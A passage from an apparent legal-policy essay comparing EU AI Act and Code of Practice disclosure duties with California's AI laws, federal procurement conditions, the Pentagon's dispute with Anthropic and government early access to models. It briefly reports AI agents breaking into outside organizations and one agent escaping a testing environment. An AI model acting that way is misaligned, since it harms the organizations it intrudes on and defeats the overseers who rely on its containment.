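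The relevant duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text, gives their developers four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, including the results, and give it to regulators on request. The main regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission.
2. Tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do.
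3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used in training, following the AI Office's template.

Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

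The template for the training-data summary requires more disclosure than California's AB 2013, which doesn't require a list of websites. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must list the large public datasets it used and name the programs it used to collect web pages. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped and disclose whether it trained on its own users' data.

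### The Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice explains what a risk assessment should contain in more detail than Article 55 does. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must prove compliance in some other way.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for judgments that an American state would struggle to compel. Before releasing a model, a developer must justify in a Model Report, in detail, why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves.

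The developer must also estimate, in its safety framework, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a probability distribution. If a state required American companies to publish such an estimate, a court that followed *Sanchez* could easily treat it as a forecast and apply strict scrutiny.

Incident reports are due within two days if a model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 probably fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, but they could plausibly count as serious breaches under the Code.

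The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, complaining that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. xAI and Meta still have to obey the Act.

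xAI's choice is less odd than it looks for a company that is suing over AB 2013. The chapter it signed asks much more intrusive questions than California does, but the answers go mainly to a regulator. xAI drew the same distinction between reporting to an agency and addressing the public in its case against AB 2013.

### Who gets to see the information

The Act and the Code divide the information among four groups of readers.

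| Recipient | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| **The public** | Training-data summary; shortened safety framework and Model Report, but only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| **Companies building on the model** | Documentation of its capabilities and limitations |
| **AI Office, without asking** | Full framework, full Model Report and serious-incident reports, for models with systemic risk |
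| **AI Office and national regulators, on request** | Technical documentation, including training methods and test results |

SB 53 gives the public more information than the Code does, because a large developer must publish the framework itself as well as its risk summaries. Under the Code, a developer publishes only summaries, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only if publication is necessary to deal with the risk. The AI Office gets the full versions, redacted only where national security law requires it, but the Act obliges it to keep what it receives confidential.

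The main weakness of the substitution argument is that Europe keeps confidential most of the judgments about danger that California may be unable to make companies disclose. Europe does make companies publish facts about training data, but California can probably require that itself.

Americans could still benefit indirectly. If the AI Office read a Model Report and demanded better safeguards, a company that sells the same model worldwide might well add them everywhere. The model would then be safer, but American voters wouldn't learn how dangerous it had been.

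### What developers have published so far

The duty to publish training-data summaries took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. Four months later, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for the newest models from OpenAI, Google or the French company Mistral. In August 2026, just after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries. The group's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that the group thinks should have one but don't. Some of the growth reflects new models, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines helped.

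The summaries give little detail. Although the template asks for domains, the researchers found in August that no developer had named the websites it scraped. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, so a newspaper couldn't check whether its articles were included. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation.

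Anthropic's documents allow a rough comparison between European and Californian disclosure. Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's statement under California's AB 2013 as more structured than OpenAI's short one, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that both companies stayed general and withheld details about particular datasets. In Europe, Anthropic publishes separate summaries for different Claude models, and the AI Accountability Lab says these often show important differences between models. But the summaries name no scraped websites and are vague about when Anthropic collected the data. The lab gives most of them a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The stricter European template has therefore made it easier for readers to compare models, but has given them little more information about where the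 data came from.

The lab campaigns for fuller disclosure and designed its own grades, so a company could fairly dispute a C, but it would have a harder time disputing that a list of websites is missing. Pleias, a small developer, got an A+ on both measures, so the template can be followed, though a company that trains on open data has less to hide.

xAI has published European summaries too. The one for Grok 4.5 got a C for usefulness, slightly better than the grades for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This could affect the California case in two ways. Once xAI has published a fact in Europe, it can hardly claim that the same fact is a trade secret in California. On the other hand, it could argue that California has less need to compel a statement that anyone can already find online.

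### Whether Europe will enforce the rules

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted or withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California can seek at most $1 million per violation of SB 53.

These powers took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026. The EU had just amended the Act through the digital omnibus, a package that delayed many rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028 but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, for example by clarifying its power to carry out inspections. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

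The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents in which their AI agents had broken into outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

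Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from "a company blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). European regulators can ask better follow-up questions than the American public can, but in this case they depended on the same voluntary disclosure to learn of the incident.

The Office also has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had backed a proposal for 100 staff in the AI safety unit alone, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also urged the Commission to offer technical experts much higher pay, because many would otherwise join bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

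The best evidence of how Europe treats an American company that resists transparency comes from the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under that law. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. The advertising archive is the closest parallel to a training-data summary, because both require a company to publish facts about its own business.

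The fine shows that the Commission is willing to punish a powerful American company for poor disclosure. But the investigation took almost two years, and an AI developer can replace a model several times in that period. The fine also angered the American government. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on American technology companies and the American people. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. The Commission imposed the fine despite earlier American criticism of the law, but it could decide that a dispute over missing website lists isn't worth a trade conflict.

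### Models that Europe doesn't reach

A developer can avoid the Act for a particular model by not releasing it in Europe. Meta similarly withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, before these duties applied, and blamed regulatory uncertainty. A company would lose a lot of revenue by keeping its main product out of a market as large as Europe, but much less by delaying a specialized model or offering it only to American customers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission, responding to a journalist's question in September 2026, warned that it could recall models but would not comment on which versions were available in the EU.

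Models that a company uses only internally are a larger gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the Code, companies should take account of models they are developing or using, but the full Model Report is due only when a model goes on sale. SB 53, by contrast, covers risk from internal use. Experts already dispute whether the AI Act covers the agent incidents, perhaps partly because OpenAI's agent escaped from a testing environment.

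### Europe's own limits on disclosure

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects companies' freedom of expression and freedom to conduct a business, but it allows laws to limit these rights if the limits are necessary and proportionate. A developer could therefore argue in a European court that having to justify its risks is disproportionate. Its case would be weaker than in California because the Charter has no equivalent of the American presumption against content-based laws, and because the Code is voluntary and keeps most of the answers confidential.

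Trade secrets are a more immediate limit. The Commission says it varied the level of detail in the training-data template to protect them, and regulators must keep what they receive confidential. AB 2013 has no trade-secret provision, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Europe thus avoided some of the objections xAI raised in California, partly by requiring companies to disclose less to the public.

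### Whose questions the disclosures answer

The Commission designed the training-data summary to help people exercise their rights under EU law, and gives copyright holders as the main example. A list of scraped domains would help a publisher decide whether to complain, but it would be less useful to an American hospital that wants to know whether a developer trained its model on medical records.

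The EU and the American states want much the same information about catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the systemic risks, as the state laws do, and adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. METR (2025) drafted a single model framework that draws on both the Code and SB 53. But the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the European market, and an incident report in Brussels doesn't help emergency officials in Sacramento who need to respond within hours. American voters also have no say over the European rules. The omnibus delayed the high-risk duties for European reasons, and the Commission can revise its template without consulting anyone in the United States.

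An American state could still ask a developer for a confidential copy of the Model Report it had already sent to the AI Office, instead of ordering it to write a risk report. The EU's confidentiality rules restrict the officials who receive the report, not the developer that wrote it. Because the developer wouldn't have to write anything new, its speech claim should be weaker than the one in *NetChoice*, where California made businesses form and write down opinions about harm to children. The developer could reply that the state was still collecting its opinions, and that argument would be stronger if officials wanted to publish them. The state would also get nothing on models the developer never released in Europe.

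## Procurement and funding conditions as routes to disclosure

American governments buy AI as well as regulate it. A state that can't order a developer to write a risk report could refuse to buy the developer's model without one. The developer could still stay silent by giving up the sale. The Supreme Court gives governments much more freedom to attach conditions to their spending than to compel speech directly, but it still limits the statements they can require in exchange for money.

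### What a government may ask for in return for money

A government doesn't have to offer anyone a grant or a contract, but the rule against unconstitutional conditions bars it from using one to make people give up a right that it couldn't take away directly. A strict reading of that rule would forbid many ordinary contracts, because suppliers routinely agree to disclose information they could otherwise withhold. The Supreme Court has therefore had to separate acceptable terms from improper pressure.

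In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, five to four, regulations that barred clinics from using federal family planning grants to counsel patients about abortion or refer them for one. The Court reasoned that the regulations limited what the funded project did and left clinics free to discuss abortion in separate programs at their own expense. Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, thought the government was suppressing one viewpoint among people who depended on its money.

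The rule on military recruiters in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) was also a funding condition, since universities whose law schools broke it would lose federal money. The justices unanimously upheld the condition, reasoning that Congress could have ordered the schools to admit recruiters without offering any money, so it could also attach that duty to a grant. By the same reasoning, a state could require its contractors to publish a safety framework if a court would uphold a law imposing that duty directly. But the state would then have little need to use its contracts, and the argument doesn't help a state whose direct mandate would be struck down.

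The Supreme Court rejected a funding condition, six to two, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), usually called *AOSI*. Congress had offered billions of dollars to fight HIV/AIDS abroad, but only to groups with "a policy explicitly opposing prostitution". Some groups objected because they worked with prostitutes and wanted to stay neutral. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that specify what the government is paying for from conditions that use its money to control speech outside the program. This condition was the second kind, because a group that has to adopt a belief as its own can't drop it when it spends private donations.

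Roberts admitted that the line is "hardly clear", since a government can describe almost any condition as part of its program. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that a government may choose partners who share its aims and that the pledge was a sensible way to find them.

These three cases involved grants. The main case on contractors is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and the county commissioners ended his contract after he criticized them at meetings and in local newspapers. The Court held, seven to two, that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing work in retaliation for their speech. Judges must weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interests as a customer, much as they do for public employees. The justices didn't decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has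 the same protection.

The cases suggest that a government can require statements that help it choose, use or supervise what it is buying, but can't use the purchase to dictate what a company says in the rest of its business.

### Four clauses in an AI contract

A procurement clause requiring a model card for the model sold is easy to defend, because a customer needs to know what it is getting. A model card is the developer's description of a model's training, test results and known risks. Even the card's judgments about risk are part of the service, like an engineer's opinion of a bridge.

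The Fifth Circuit's ruling for Texas booksellers is a reason for some caution about requiring model cards, because the booksellers, like AI developers, had to evaluate the products they sold. But Texas planned to publish the booksellers' ratings and could overrule them. The developer would write the model card in its own words, and only the purchasing agency would receive it.

A contract could require the developer to publish test results for the model an agency buys. The agency needs the results, but it may not need everyone else to have them. A city could answer that residents deserve to know how well a model works if it helps decide their benefit claims. That justifies publishing tests of the version the city uses for those claims, but not every test the developer has run. A safer contract would give the city the results and the right to publish them itself. The developer might charge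 more for this because other customers would see the results too.

A contract clause that requires a developer to publish a safety framework for all its models covers products the agency isn't buying. A state could argue that the developer's general security matters to the purchase, since thieves who get into the company's systems might steal or alter the model the state uses. That is a good reason to ask for the security policy, but not to make the developer tell the public how it would handle some future model. The clause is vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge unless a court would uphold a law that imposes the duty directly, as SB 53 does.

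A state might buy only from companies that declare AI an extinction risk, or only from those that deny it. *AOSI* rules out both conditions. The state could still pay a company to write a leaflet about AI risk in the state's name, because it would then be buying the message itself.

### What federal agencies ask for

The White House's Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies how to buy AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, concentrates on testing. Contracts must let agencies evaluate a system regularly, and vendors must give them the access and time to do it. Agencies that run their own evaluations must use data the vendor can't see, so the vendor can't tune the model to the test. The contract must also describe how the vendor tests its product.

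The December 2025 memorandum M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out a presidential order against "woke AI". It concerns truthfulness and political neutrality rather than catastrophic risk. When agencies buy a large language model, they must request at least:

- the developer's policy on acceptable use;
- a model, system or data card;
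- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the neutrality rules.

OMB notes that the cards often summarize training, identified risks and test scores. Federal buyers can therefore get much of the information a state would want about a model's dangers, even though OMB wants it for another purpose.

An agency can also ask about a model's built-in instructions, content filters and bias tests. It can ask which changes the developer made to comply with rules other than the federal government's, which would include European and state AI laws. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Agencies should make the disclosure terms material to the contract, so they can end it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

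Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism is fair for M-26-04 because developers write the required documents and agencies need to update existing contracts only where practicable. M-25-22 partly addresses the criticism by giving agencies a way to test the product themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, proposed a broader clause on March 6, 2026. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explains that the clause would have required contractors to identify the AI systems they used to perform a contract. It would also have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose".

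GSA's revised proposal, published in June, retreated from that license and exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a clause aimed at contractors that process government data through language models. Vendors can thus bargain over a purchasing clause in a way they can't over a statute, and a government may concede as much as GSA did in June.

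### Who has to disclose, and who gets to read it

Neither OMB memorandum requires vendors to publish anything. M-25-22 requires only that contracts not prevent agencies from disclosing test results internally. A journalist could request the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts confidential business information.

These rules apply only to companies that sell to the government, so they don't cover a developer with no government customers or a model that a company uses only internally. An agency that buys through a reseller may learn less, because the reseller depends on what the developer will share. OMB also excuses agencies from applying M-26-04 to models they get under a free open-source license. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems, and M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

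Federal purchasing could reach most of the leading American developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A purchasing clause could therefore require xAI to disclose information that it is fighting in court to avoid publishing, although only the agency would see it.

### State purchasing and federal grants

States can also use procurement to require disclosure. California already asks bidders to disclose whether their product or service includes generative AI and to complete a factsheet about it. It could also ask for test results for the model being offered. A small state has less leverage, since a developer might give up the sale rather than disclose, but states already buy many products jointly and could agree on common terms.

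The federal government can also use its money to discourage state AI laws. DWT (2025) describes the December 2025 executive order as an attempt to preempt or penalize burdensome state regulation. The order puts some federal broadband money at risk for states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". The Commerce Department had to list those laws by March 11, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*.

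A state would challenge such a condition under the Constitution's limits on federal spending rather than the First Amendment. Conditions on grants must come from Congress, be clear when a state accepts the money, and relate to the purpose of the program. They also can't be so severe that a state has no real choice. A broadband grant has little to do with whether AI developers report safety incidents, so California would have a good argument if it lost that money over SB 53.

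The same order proposes a federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt states' own AI purchasing. This administration is therefore less likely to try to override a clause in a state contract than a statute that covers every developer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company can lose a lot of money by refusing a powerful customer's terms. In the fall of 2025, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its Claude models and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

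On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors couldn't do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal category for threats such as sabotage. It relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

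On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The strongest evidence was a Pentagon memo that blamed the increased risk mainly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The limits on use had also been in place for two years, during which officials praised the product and gave the company a high security clearance.

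Lin thought *Umbehr*'s balancing test didn't apply because the government had done more than end a contract, as a customer can. It had used its sovereign power to order a ban across the government and a boycott by private contractors. She added that the government would lose even under that test, because its measures went far beyond the risk it described. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

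The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where two of three judges upheld the decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on speech. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy, but he found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept buying from the company until it refused the contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute didn't authorize the exclusion, so she didn't reach the speech claim.

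The judges also disagreed about the danger. Katsas emphasized that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had sometimes blocked government users' requests. Lin examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency had been using the commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The rulings conflict partly because the courts reviewed different actions. Katsas considered an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, while Lin also considered the government-wide ban and the boycott. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why it would forbid a contractor to use Claude for unrelated civilian work. This difference doesn't fully reconcile the rulings, because the judges also gave different accounts of the Pentagon's motive.

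On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree.

If Katsas's reasoning stands, a defense agency might exclude a developer for refusing to hand over test results that the agency considers essential to national security. His reasoning shouldn't help an agency that demands a statement of belief, because Anthropic refused a term about how the Pentagon could use a product, and requiring an opinion about AI risk would itself violate *AOSI*.

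The dispute may also make developers less candid. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns of more uncertainty for contractors. A developer that publishes a frank account of what its model refuses to do might give a future customer a reason to exclude it.

### Early access to new models

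In an executive order of June 2, 2026, the government also called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine the most capable models before release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that officials get up to 30 days of access before a developer shares the model with trusted partners, and that a classified testing process determines which models are covered.

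Early access avoids much of the compelled-speech problem because officials test the model and reach their own conclusions. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that no statute authorized.

But the administration could use other laws. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on July 1. Two weeks after the withdrawal, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

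Adam Conner argues in the article that these steps together amount to licensing, and he repeated the description in Lawfare that October, in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). He writes for a liberal think tank that opposes the administration, but he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His inference that OpenAI gave way to an implicit threat is plausible given the timing, although OpenAI described only a request.

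Conner also notes that the administration hasn't released its framework for examining companies' AI models, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. The White House and leading AI companies did publish a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in October. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open.

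A developer would have trouble suing over an arrangement it had formally accepted, even if it thought officials were asking for too much. It would have a stronger case if officials allowed it to release a model only after changing what the model tells users. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can't suppress speech by threatening companies that do business with the speaker. A developer could argue that officials also can't suppress its speech by threatening to keep its product off the market.
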